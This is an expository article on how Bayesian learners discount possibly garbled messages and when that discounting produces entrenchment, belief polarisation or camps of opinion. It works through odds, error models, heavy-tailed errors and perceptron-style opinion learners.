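# How Bayesian Learners Discount Unreliable Sources, and When This Polarises Beliefs

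## Bayesian updating, garbled messages and the ways two beliefs can move

A Bayesian learner is a person, or a model of one, who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Much of that evidence comes second-hand, from witnesses, newspapers, instruments and acquaintances, and can be garbled. Garbling is any process that makes the message received differ from what an accurate source would have said. A learner who suspects garbling discounts the message, giving it less influence than the same words would have from a fully trusted source. Philosophers, economists and psychologists study discounting largely because it may affect disagreement. Two people who distrust different sources can follow the same news and end up no closer in their beliefs, or even further apart.

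Suppose a visitor to a town is 90 per cent sure that the museum opens on Mondays, and a stranger tells her that it does not. Either she is wrong or the message is, perhaps because the stranger mixed up the days, misheard the question or meant to mislead her. A Bayesian weighs the two explanations by how probable each was beforehand and how well it accounts for what the stranger said.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and log-odds

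The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the visitor thinks that strangers answer such questions correctly four times in five, so the source's reliability is 0.8 and its error rate, written ε, is 0.2. A stranger will then say "closed" with probability 0.2 if the museum opens on Mondays and 0.8 if it does not. The ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, which lowers the odds that the museum opens from 9:1 to 9:4, or from a probability of 0.9 to about 0.69. She still thinks the museum probably opens on Mondays, so she now thinks the stranger is probably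 mistaken. The update that lowered her belief in the claim also raised the chance she gives to an error from 0.2 to 0.69.

A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it alone, as Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, spell out. The starting belief affects how far the probability moves but has no bearing on the direction. (Some authors write the ratio the other way up. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, do so, and in their formulas a ratio above 1 lowers belief.)

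Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On this scale, the log-odds, the visitor starts at 2.20, the stranger's answer subtracts 1.39, and she ends at 0.81. A second stranger who independently gives the same answer subtracts another 1.39, which brings her to −0.58, or a probability of 0.36, so she changes her mind. The second answer counts in full only if it is independent, and it would add nothing if the second stranger had merely repeated what the first one said.

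The likelihood ratio depends on what the learner assumes about how the message came about; Bayes' rule does not supply it. In an example from Jern and colleagues, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Both then reason correctly, but Alice believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

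### Why the direction cannot be foreseen

Before the stranger answers, the visitor can work out what she will believe afterwards in either case. She expects to hear "open" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which would raise her belief to 0.97. She expects "closed" with probability 0.26, which would lower it to 0.69. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.90, exactly where she began. In general, for a claim H and a message that either arrives (E) or does not (not-E):

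P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

This holds because each term on the right is the probability that the claim is true and the message turns out a particular way. Together, the two terms cover every way the claim can be true.

The visitor still knows that a rise is nearly three times as probable as a fall, though it would be much smaller. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give a case with similar proportions. An analyst has seen five successes in a row and is about 84 per cent confident that the process behind them is something other than a fair coin. The next trial has an 80 per cent chance of adding 0.06 to that confidence and a 20 per cent chance of removing 0.24, so the expected change is zero. A Bayesian cannot expect to move one way on average, because anyone who expected that should have moved already.

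The rule limits discounting. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, by Yudkowsky, gives the example of the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, where a wicked life proved guilt and so did a virtuous one, since witches were said to feign virtue. Similarly, a listener who wants to dismiss denials as garbled must also give less weight to confirmations. If the visitor raises her estimate of the error rate from 0.2 to 0.4, "closed" lowers her belief only to 0.86, but "open" now raises it only to 0.93.

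The rule applies to the learner's own expectations. An onlooker who has overheard the stranger telling other tourists "closed" can predict that the visitor's confidence will fall. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, uses this distinction to explain how a theorist can model two Bayesians who are bound to drift apart on a given message, although neither could have expected to drift. He also argues that real people routinely break the rule. Someone who resolves to read only the direst climate reports can expect to end up with a higher estimate of extreme weather. A standard Bayesian who knew how she had chosen her reading would allow for it in advance, so her estimate would not change on average.

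### Three kinds of garbling

How much to discount depends on what the learner thinks goes wrong, and three models cover most of the literature.

The simplest kind of garbling is flipping, where the answer is inverted with probability ε, whatever the truth. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − ε)/ε, and a "no" has the inverse. At ε = 0.5 the ratio is 1, and the answer is no more informative than a coin toss. Above 0.5 the answer is wrong more often than right, so a listener who knows this should take a "yes" as evidence for "no".

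In the random-answer model, which Henderson and Gebharter adopt from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, the source is perfectly accurate with probability ρ. Otherwise it answers at random, saying "yes" with some fixed probability a regardless of the facts. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 1 + ρ/(a(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.6 and a = 0.5 this is 4, the same as for a flipping source with an error rate of 0.2, so the two models are interchangeable when the guesser is even-handed. They differ when the guesser favours one answer. If ρ is still 0.6 but the guesser says "yes" nine times in ten, a "yes" has a ratio of only about 2.7, while a "no", which a guesser would rarely give, has a ratio of 1/16. The models also differ in that a "yes" from a random-answer source never counts against the claim, however little the listener trusts the source, because at worst the source is guessing.

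Slanting is garbling by someone with an aim. Suppose the stranger sells boat trips and would rather the visitor did not go to the museum. He says "closed" whenever it is closed, and also three times out of four when it is open. His "closed" has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and lowers the visitor's belief that it is open from 0.90 only to 0.87, whereas an "open" from him would make the visitor certain, because he has no motive to say it falsely. Asking him again tomorrow would not help much, as he will still have the same motive. A sender can slant messages without lying, as with the researchers Jern and colleagues consider, who tend to arrive at findings that fit what they already thought. Slant is awkward for the listener because she has to guess the aim as well as the rate of error, and two listeners who guess opposite aims will discount opposite messages.

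### What can happen to two people, or to many

Writers on disagreement use "polarisation" in several senses. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) count nine in *Understanding Polarization* and do not regard the list as complete. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, traces much of the apparent conflict over whether Bayesians can polarise to differing definitions. The outcomes below differ in ways that matter for garbling. The numbers are invented probabilities that two people give to one claim, before and after updating.

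| Outcome | One person | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | 0.90 → 0.89 | (no second person needed) |
| Parallel updating | 0.80 → 0.94 | 0.20 → 0.50 |
| Contrary updating, convergent | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.35 |
| Contrary updating, divergent (belief polarisation) | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.80 → 0.70, then no further | 0.20 → 0.30, then no further |
| Split into camps | 0.60 → 0.97, with all her group | 0.40 → 0.05, with all his group |

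Entrenchment means that a belief becomes hard to move. The denial that would once have lowered the visitor's belief from 0.90 to 0.69 now lowers it only to 0.89. Becoming entrenched has not moved her belief further from anyone else's.

In parallel updating, both people change their belief in the same direction. This always happens when they agree on the likelihood ratio of an informative message, however different their starting points. The gap between them can still widen. A message with a ratio of 4 moves one person from 0.50 to 0.80 and another from 0.10 to 0.31, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.49, although both have added the same 1.39 to their log-odds. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (2021) reports numerical experiments in which two decision-makers receive identical noisy information. The distance between their beliefs shrinks on average, but it can grow along the way. A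 widening gap alone is therefore poor evidence that two people read a message differently.

In contrary updating, two people's beliefs move in opposite directions, which requires their likelihood ratios to lie on opposite sides of 1. Contrary updating can bring their beliefs closer together or drive them further apart, and in the second case it is called belief polarisation. Henderson and Gebharter give the example of two doctors who see the same positive test but disagree about the patient's blood sugar, which affects what the result means. Alice's probability for the disease rises from 0.8 to 0.88, while Bob's falls from 0.2 to 0.08. Jern and colleagues reserve "polarisation" for pairs like this, who start with opposing beliefs and both become more certain, as supporters and opponents of the death penalty appeared to do in a much-cited 1979 experiment. They would say that two people who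 move from 0.80 to 0.88 and from 0.60 to 0.50 have merely diverged. Henderson and Gebharter's usage covers both cases and is more convenient because the mechanism is the same.

Both definitions require that the two people take in the same evidence, which is a stronger condition than having access to it. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) describes two people who start with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 and receive the same two-part signal. The first part takes no effort to read and raises their beliefs to 0.78 and 0.39. The second part points the other way and takes effort to read. Only the person who started at 0.3 finds it worth reading, and her belief falls to 0.14. To an observer this looks like polarisation on shared evidence, but the other person read only the first part.

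All of this concerns a single round. Disagreement is persistent if two people never agree, however much shared evidence they receive. Danenberg separates divergence after one signal from divergence that survives an endless sequence of them, since a pair can polarise after one message and agree after many more. The pair in the table do the reverse, moving towards each other but stopping before they agree. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) makes a similar distinction for whole communities, where disagreement on the way to consensus does not count as polarisation unless it is at least roughly stable.

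A population splits into camps when it ends in groups whose members agree with each other and no longer influence the other groups. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), simulated scientists trust a colleague's evidence less the further that colleague's opinion is from their own. The camps are stable if trust falls fast enough with distance that they stop influencing each other. If even distant colleagues keep a little influence, the camps drift back together, though perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice. A stable split counts as polarisation in several of the senses that Bramson and colleagues list, including the number of groups, the agreement within each and the distance between them.

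Social psychologists use "group polarization" in another sense, to mean the tendency of a group to become more extreme after discussion, in the direction its members already leaned (Sunstein 1999, *The Law of Group Polarization*). In early experiments, James Stoner asked groups of management students how much risk someone should take in situations such as leaving a secure job for an uncertain one, and twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their members had on average beforehand. Five people whose beliefs all move from around 0.65 to 0.85 during a discussion have polarised in this sense, although they still agree with one another. Henderson and Gebharter, however, use the same phrase for subgroups of a society whose beliefs move apart.

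A listener who can always dismiss a message as garbled has less reason to change her mind, so suspicion of garbling has an obvious link to entrenchment. Whether it can do more is much less obvious. The question is when such suspicion only slows changes in belief, when it moves two people's beliefs in opposite directions after the same message, and when it divides a population into camps that no longer listen to each other.

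## How much one message counts when the error rate is known

The easiest listener to analyse knows how often messages are wrong and never revises that error rate. When a claim is either true or false, becoming more certain never makes her give a message less weight, even if the message barely changes her belief. When the question is how large something is, she may give a surprising answer almost no weight. The difference comes from what she expects a garbled message to look like.

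### A yes-or-no claim

Under the flipping model, a denial from a stranger with error rate ε has a likelihood ratio of ε/(1 − ε), so in logarithms:

log-odds after a denial = log-odds before − ln((1 − ε)/ε)

A confirmation adds the same amount. The listener's earlier belief sets the starting point but not the size of the step, because how sure she is about the museum does not affect how often strangers get it wrong.

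Suppose a museum guide is 99 per cent sure that the museum opens on Mondays, and a tourist is 60 per cent sure. A stranger with an error rate of 0.2 tells them both that it is closed on Mondays, which lowers each person's log-odds by 1.39. The guide's belief falls from 0.99 to 0.96 and the tourist's from 0.60 to 0.27. The table shows how their beliefs change as more strangers, all independent and equally reliable, give the same answer.

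| Denials heard | Guide | Tourist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

One denial barely changes the guide's belief that the museum is open, but after four she thinks it is probably closed. The first denial lowered her belief by only 3 percentage points and the fourth by 33, although they carried the same evidential weight. The same evidence moves a probability by fewer points when it is close to 0 or 100 per cent. The first denial nearly quadrupled the chance she gave to being wrong, but only from 1 per cent to 3.9 per cent. At this error rate, a single denial can lower a listener's belief by at most about 33 percentage points, and only if that belief starts at two thirds.

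The guide also ends up thinking it 96 per cent likely that the stranger made a mistake, while the tourist thinks it 27 per cent likely. Both gave his answer the same likelihood ratio, one quarter, so the guide did not discount it more heavily. Their conclusions differ because the guide had stronger prior reason to think the answer wrong.

The first denial widens the gap between their beliefs from 0.39 to 0.69, as can happen in parallel updating, but the gap closes again as denials accumulate. If they had disagreed about the error rate, with the guide putting it at 0.3 and the tourist at 0.1, they would have taken steps of different lengths in the same direction.

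The number of denials needed to bring the guide's credence below one half depends on the error rate. She needs two at ε = 0.05, twelve at ε = 0.4 and 115 at ε = 0.49. Learning is therefore very slow when the error rate is high, but it still happens if the errors are independent.

This way of counting comes from opinion dynamics, the study of how views spread through a population. In the model in *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems* (Martins, 2007), people see only which of two options a neighbour chooses, and each choice shifts their log-odds by a fixed step. If the neighbour picks the better option 70 per cent of the time, the step is 0.85. Martins measures the strength of an opinion by the number of contrary choices it would take to reverse it. Someone who would need to see 800 contrary choices before switching gives the rival option a probability of about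 10⁻²⁹⁵ if neighbours are 70 per cent reliable, about 10⁻¹⁴ if they are 51 per cent reliable, and just under 4 per cent if they are 50.1 per cent reliable.

A stated probability can therefore be a poor guide to how stubborn somebody is. Martins (2020), in *Extremism definitions in opinion dynamics models*, compares a person who thinks one of two options must be the best with a person looking for the right mixture of the two. Given the same messages, they switch preference at the same moments. Yet the person who thinks one option must be the best can be practically certain, with a probability of about 1 − 10⁻³⁰⁰, when the person looking for a mixture favours 93 per cent of one option and 7 per cent of the other.

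The step is constant only if the listener thinks the speaker's errors are independent of her own view. Neighbours often defer to each other, and Martins (2018), in *A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates*, models listeners who allow for this. Suppose the guide has told everyone that the museum opens on Mondays. A deferential colleague might agree with her 90 per cent of the time if she is right, but contradict her only 60 per cent of the time if she is wrong. Agreement from this colleague adds 0.81 to the guide's log-odds and disagreement subtracts 1.79, so she should give dissent from someone who usually agrees with her more than twice the weight of assent.

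### An estimate on a scale

When the answer to a question is a number, the listener can learn something about the speaker from how surprising a message is. Suppose the tourist wonders what share of the town's residents have ever been inside the museum. Her best estimate is 0.4, and her uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. A resident tells her his own estimate.

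If she were sure that the resident knew something about the matter, and that his errors followed a normal curve as wide as her own, she would settle halfway between his figure and her own estimate of 0.4. She would move to 0.45 if he said 0.5 and to 0.65 if he said 0.9. This rule gives the most influence to the people who disagree with her most. It also leaves her equally confident in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.07, even though neither she nor the resident thought 0.65 was plausible in the second case.

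Martins (2018), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*, changes one assumption. The speaker is informed with probability p and otherwise picks a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. This extends the random-answer model to answers on a scale. The listener must calculate the probability that the answer came from an informed speaker.

Write x for her estimate, y for his answer, d for the gap between them and θ for the true share. A guesser gives any answer with probability density 1. For an informed speaker, she considers each possible value of θ, multiplies her own belief in that value by the probability density of his answer if it were true, and adds up the results. Both curves are normal with standard deviation σ, so the exponent in the product is

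−[(θ − x)² + (y − θ)²] / 2σ² = −(θ − m)² / σ² − d² / 4σ²

where m is the midpoint between x and y. Only the first term on the right depends on θ, and it sums to σ√π. With the constants of the two normal curves, the density of his answer if he is informed comes to

g(d) = exp(−d² / 4σ²) / (2σ√π)

This is a normal curve with variance 2σ². The variance doubles because an informed answer can differ from hers for two separate reasons, her own error and his, and the variances of independent errors add. Bayes' rule then gives the probability w that he was informed, now that she has heard him, and her new estimate:

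w = p·g(d) / (p·g(d) + 1 − p)

new estimate = x + w·d/2

If he was informed, her estimate would move halfway to his answer, and if he was guessing, it would not change. Her new estimate is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each case. With p = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| He says | Gap | Chance he is informed (w) | She moves | Her new standard deviation |
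|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.071 | 0.092 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.061 | 0.116 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.115 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

The resident moves her answer most, by 0.073, when he disagrees moderately, with an answer about 0.23 away from hers. Larger gaps move her less because she increasingly suspects that he is making his answer up. Her opinion of him starts at 0.7, rises if his answer is within about 0.2 of hers, and falls if it is further away.

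A middling answer also makes her less sure than before she asked. When he says 0.7, she puts 41 per cent weight on the truth being around 0.55 and 59 per cent on her old belief, and the combined distribution is wider than either one alone. A listener who trusted him completely would have become more confident whatever he said.

Martins gives g as a normal curve with variance σ², and repeats that version in 2020. This variance accounts for the speaker's error but not the listener's own uncertainty. Two independent treatments use the sum of the two variances, as derived here. Adams, White and Araujo (2022), in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics*, use the sum when they test the rule in an online game, where it predicted players' answers reasonably well if the two estimates overlapped but not if they were far apart. Chen and Zaman (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for opinion dynamics models*,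 reach it in a theorem about sources that mix good and bad signals. Martins's formula has the right shape, but it makes the listener start ignoring messages at too small a gap. At a gap of 0.1 she moves 0.042 under both formulas, but at 0.3 she moves 0.014 under Martins's instead of 0.061, and at 0.5 about 0.00001 instead of 0.003.

How far away does an answer have to be before she thinks it more likely than not that he is guessing? Setting w to one half gives

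d² = 4σ² · ln[ p / ((1 − p) · 2σ√π) ]

For the tourist this is a gap of 0.27. If she thought only one resident in a hundred would guess, instead of three in ten, the gap would rise only to 0.47, because p enters through a logarithm. If her own standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.1, it would fall to 0.07. A confident listener therefore dismisses people over much smaller disagreements, but only because Martins has her assume that informed people are as precise as she is, so their answers should be close to hers.

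Many older models of opinion assume such a cut-off. In "bounded confidence" models, people average their view with anyone whose view lies within a set distance and ignore everyone else. Under the Bayesian rule, a distant speaker's influence shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Martins shows that rounding w to a fixed value within some distance and to zero beyond it turns the Bayesian rule into a bounded confidence model. The simulated populations also settled into several clusters of opinion when σ was small.

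### Why the shape of the errors matters

Martins's speaker, who either knows or guesses, is one case of a more general result in statistics. A listener can learn about the truth from a message only to the extent that some possible truths make that message more probable than others do. How much more probable depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error grows.

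Suppose the tourist is comparing two possible true values, 0.4 and 0.5. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.5 for three answers the resident might give, under four assumptions about his errors. Every error curve has a scale of 0.1. The last column shows how far she moves from her starting estimate of 0.4 if he says 0.9.

| Shape of his errors | He says 0.6 | He says 0.7 | He says 0.9 | She moves at 0.9 |
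|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5 | 12 | 90 | 0.25 |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Cauchy (much heavier tails) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Informed (p = 0.7) or guessing | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.003 | 0.003 |

Under normal errors, a mistake of 0.5 is so much rarer than a mistake of 0.4 that an answer of 0.9 favours a truth 0.4 away over one 0.5 away by 90 to 1. The listener can explain a wild answer only by moving towards it. Under Cauchy errors, large mistakes are less rare, and a mistake of 0.5 is nearly as probable as one of 0.4, so the answer of 0.9 does little to separate the two truths. If the resident may be guessing, 0.9 is almost equally probable under both truths, because a guesser might say it in either case.

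Chen and Zaman use this to derive several models of opinion from one framework. They show that if the listener's own belief is confined to a narrow range, the distance she moves is roughly proportional to the slope of the logarithm of the error curve at the gap between her view and the message. For normal errors, that slope grows in proportion to the gap, which gives the simple averaging in Morris DeGroot's 1974 model. For Laplace errors, the slope is constant, so there is a limit to how far she moves, however extreme the message. For Cauchy errors, it rises and then declines, and a listener with a normal belief moves about 2σ²/d when the gap d is large. When the message is close to her own view, she averages the two under all three kinds of error, though with different weights, so the tails of the error curve noticeably affect how far she moves only when the gap is large.

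Statisticians knew the principle long before anyone applied it to opinions. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the idea of using heavy-tailed curves to handle conflicting information to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. It credits Dennis Lindley with a first analysis in 1968, and Philip Dawid (1973), Bruce Hill (1974) and Anthony O'Hagan (1979) with a formal theory. They were concerned with outliers, measurements far from where the rest of the evidence points. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review the fifty years of work that followed in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. Models built on normal curves typically resolve a conflict between sources with an answer in between, which may disagree with all of them. Heavy-tailed models typically resolve it in favour of one source, wholly or partly rejecting the other as the conflict becomes more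 extreme.

The tails also determine whether a listener keeps her prior or adopts a surprising message. The tourist doubted the resident, so she kept her own view. Chen and Zaman also consider a listener whose own prior has heavy tails and who hears from a source with normally distributed errors. When she hears something very surprising, she drops her prior and adopts the message almost entirely. Their example is a trader who has only a vague idea of what a share is worth and then reads a precise earnings report. So a theorist who assumes that people reject messages far from their own views also assumes that people think their own opinions are less prone to gross error than those of others.

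A message's distance from the listener's estimate matters in Martins's model only because a guess could land anywhere, and other kinds of garbling produce other patterns. In one of Chen and Zaman's cases, the listener's estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Half the time the source gives an honest answer with errors of the same size, and half the time it gives a stock answer close to 5 whatever the truth, as a salesman might. She largely disregards any answer between about 3 and 17, because it is more likely to be a stock answer. But 20 is too far even from the stock answer, so she treats it as honest and moves her estimate halfway, to 10. She rejects the messages that garbling explains better than honesty does, and these need not be the most extreme ones.

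### What "ignoring" a message can mean

When people complain that somebody ignored the evidence, they may mean any of several things, and a Bayesian listener can appear to do each of them for a different reason.

The guide ignored the denial only in the sense that her probability changed very little, from 0.99 to 0.96. She gave it the same weight as the tourist did, and three more like it would have changed her mind.

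A listener who barely changes her estimate may think the speaker was guessing, or she may already have much better information, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a curator estimates the share of residents who have visited at 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and hears 0.55 from a resident whose errors, if he is informed, have a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance she gives to his being informed rises from 70 to 76 per cent, but her estimate moves by only 0.004 because her own information is much more precise than his. If she expected any informed person to be as precise as she is, she would put the chance that he is informed at about 1 in 39,000, and her estimate would hardly move at all. Her estimate rounds to 0.40 in both cases, but only in the second has she dismissed him. If the curator who credits him heard from 25 people she knew to be informed, and their answers averaged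 0.55, she would move halfway to 0.55.

A message that she has almost dismissed can still count later if others agree with it. Suppose six residents independently tell the tourist 0.9, each of them informed with probability 0.7 and otherwise guessing. The first answer moves her estimate by only 0.003. If she keeps track of every possibility instead of reducing her belief to an average after each conversation, her total movement is 0.01 after two residents, 0.03 after three, 0.11 after four, 0.27 after five and 0.39 after six, which takes her from 0.40 to 0.79. Guesses would scatter across the whole scale, so six people are unlikely to agree on 0.9 unless they know something.

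Finally, she may have given the message no evidential weight, which means a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. This is the only sense in which she learns nothing. It happens when a yes-or-no source has an error rate of 0.5, or when she is certain that the speaker is guessing. Repeating the message then makes no difference. Four or even four thousand denials from people who answer by tossing a coin would leave the guide at 0.99.

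## The learner with many connected opinions

The guide and the tourist each had one belief to revise. People usually hold many connected opinions, so an argument about one question can change their minds about another that nobody mentioned. Caticha, Cesar and Vicente (2015), in *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?*, built a learner with connected opinions. They report that if it allows for errors in communication, it "ignores disagreeing opinions on issues about which it has a strong opinion". Their formula supports a weaker claim than this quotation, which suggests that strong opinions become entrenched. Some of the learner's resistance to disagreement also comes from an approximation that Bayes' rule does not require.

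### Opinions as weighted sums

Suppose a member of the museum's board judges every proposal by how much it helps visitors, with a weight of 1, and how much money it saves, with a weight of 0.5. Opening on Mondays rates 0.8 for visitors and −0.6 for savings, so it scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and she supports it. Raising the entry price rates −0.6 for visitors and 0.8 for savings, so it scores −0.2, and she opposes it.

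The model represents an issue as a list of numbers such as (0.8, −0.6) and a person as a list of weights. The person's opinion on an issue is the sign of the weighted sum, and other people hear only that sign. A "yes" or "no" on one issue is therefore evidence about the speaker's weights, which also determine the speaker's opinions on every other issue. Caticha and colleagues describe each issue by five numbers, one for each concern in moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his co-workers trace moral judgements to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

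*Opinion Dynamics of Learning Agents* (Vicente, Martins and Caticha, 2008) had already modelled agents that learn their weights from each other's answers, but it used a hand-chosen rule for the size of each learning step, whereas the 2015 model derives the size from Bayes' rule. In the 2008 model, an agent takes a full step after a disagreement and a fraction δ of a step after an agreement, however strongly it holds its view. With a single issue and δ = 1, this reduces to Martins's 2007 model, in which every choice by a neighbour counts the same.

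### Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

The derivation comes from the physics of neural networks. A classifier that takes the sign of a weighted sum is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. In the 1990s physicists studied a "student" perceptron that is given random examples, each labelled by a "teacher" perceptron with unknown weights, and adjusts its own weights after each one. In 1992 Osame Kinouchi and Nestor Caticha worked out how large each adjustment should be to reduce the student's errors as fast as possible. *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts*, by Vicente, Kinouchi and Caticha, reviews the method. It is exact only for very large networks, and it requires the student's current accuracy, which the student cannot observe directly.

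The teacher may also be unreliable. Biehl, Riegler and Stechert analysed learning from noisy labels in 1995, and Copelli, Eichhorn and colleagues (1997), in *Noise robustness in multilayer neural networks*, studied students that misjudge how often labels are inverted. A student that overestimates the error rate still learns the rule completely, but more slowly. A student that badly underestimates it never learns the rule completely, and neither does one that fully trusts the teacher when there is any noise. If 40 per cent of the teacher's labels are wrong, a student that assumes a rate below 30 per cent ends up doing no better than guessing. Overestimating the error rate is therefore safer than underestimating it, at least for a student with one teacher whose errors are random.

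Opper (1996), in *Online Versus Off-line Learning from Random Examples*, gave this kind of learning a Bayesian form. The student keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the possible weights and updates it after every example. The width of the distribution tracks how much the student still has to learn, so the student no longer needs to be told how well it is performing. Caticha and colleagues replaced the teacher with a social partner. They suggest that people might learn this way because, in simulations, selection for accurate prediction drove perceptrons towards nearly the same rule. The simulations are a reason to look for the rule in people, but they are not evidence that people use it.

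### One message, step by step

The board member has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over her weights, centred on 1 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Her score for Monday opening is 0.5, with a standard deviation, written s, of 1. Her conviction, the size of the score divided by s, is 0.5. A colleague tells her he is against Monday opening, and she puts the error rate at 0.2.

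She begins with the likelihood, which is the probability of hearing "no" given each possible pair of weights. Each pair implies a "yes" or a "no" to Monday opening. The probability is 0.8 if the pair implies "no" and 0.2 if it implies "yes".

Next she works out the exact posterior. The pairs of weights that give a score of zero form a straight line across the plane of possible weights. Her colleague's answer multiplies the bell by 0.8 on one side of this line and by 0.2 on the other, so its height jumps at the line. Her log-odds on the issue itself fall by 1.39, as in the rule for yes-or-no claims, so the chance she gives to "yes" being right drops from 0.69 to 0.36.

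Each message about a new issue adds a cliff along a different line, and the distribution soon becomes too complicated to store. After every message, the model therefore replaces the distribution with the nearest Gaussian, which has the same mean and covariance (the spread of the weights and how they vary together).

The last step is to find the new mean. For a Gaussian prior, the mean moves by the covariance multiplied by the gradient of ln Z, where Z is the probability she gave to the message before hearing it:

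Z = ε + (1 − 2ε)Φ(z)

Here z is her conviction, with a plus sign if the message agrees with her and a minus sign if it disagrees. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Differentiating gives

F(z) = (1 − 2ε)φ(z) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)Φ(z)]

new weights = old weights + (σ/s) · F(z) · Cx

new s² = old s² × [1 − F(z)(F(z) + z)]

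where x is the issue, σ is +1 for a "yes" and −1 for a "no", and C is the covariance. Caticha and colleagues call F the modulation function. It is the number of standard deviations by which her score moves towards the message. (Their paper prints F without the factor 1/√(2π) that φ contains. The form here follows from their derivation and agrees with the one in Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, where the learner also revises its trust in each speaker.)

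For the board member, z is −0.5 and F is 0.55, so her weights move from 1 and 0.5 to 0.56 and 0.83. Her score for Monday opening falls from 0.5 to −0.05, so she is now narrowly against it. Her score for raising the entry price rises from −0.2 to 0.33, so she now supports it, although nobody had mentioned it. She took her colleague's "no" as evidence that money matters more than she had thought, and a higher price saves money but is worse for visitors. A third proposal, rated 0.6 for visitors and 0.8 for savings, keeps its score of 1.0 because its overlap with Monday opening is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the message was no evidence about it.

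### What suspicion does to the response

The table gives F for a learner who trusts messages completely, for one who expects one message in a hundred to be inverted, and for one who expects one message in five to be inverted.

| Message | z | F, ε = 0 | F, ε = 0.01 | F, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees, strong conviction | −3 | 3.28 | 0.38 | 0.013 |
| Disagrees | −2 | 2.37 | 1.64 | 0.15 |
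| Disagrees, weak conviction | −1 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 0.49 |
| No prior opinion | 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Agrees, weak conviction | 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Agrees | 2 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| Agrees, strong conviction | 3 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

A learner who trusts the source completely responds more strongly the more an answer surprises her. If she has a conviction of 3 and hears a contrary answer, she moves 3.28 standard deviations and changes sides, because the message cannot be wrong. An error rate of only 1 per cent cuts that response to 0.38. She had given herself only a 0.13 per cent chance of being wrong, so an inverted message is the likelier explanation. At an error rate of ε = 0.2, the response to a disagreement peaks at 0.55 standard deviations, when her conviction is about 0.55, and shrinks at higher convictions.

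The source with an error rate of 0.2 can be treated as one that guesses four times in ten. F is then the response of a completely trusting learner multiplied by the probability, given the message, that the source was not guessing. This product is 3.28 × 0.004 at z = −3 and 1.53 × 0.32 at z = −1. The tourist weighted the resident's estimates in the same way. Dietrich and Opper, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in the Presence of Outliers*, derive similar weights for a classifier whose training data include pure noise. A learner that weighted all those examples equally could not recover the true rule, however many it saw.

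Caticha and colleagues also describe the step as a move downhill on −ln Z, which they interpret as the discomfort of disagreeing. For a trusting learner, the discomfort of being contradicted grows without limit as conviction rises, and is already 6.6 at a conviction of 3. For a learner with ε = 0.2, it is 1.6 at the same conviction and can never exceed −ln 0.2, which is also about 1.6. Once the discomfort has levelled off, changing opinion barely reduces it, so the learner hardly moves towards the speaker. Caticha and colleagues add that the learner is not trying to reduce discomfort, just as a falling rock is not trying to reduce its energy.

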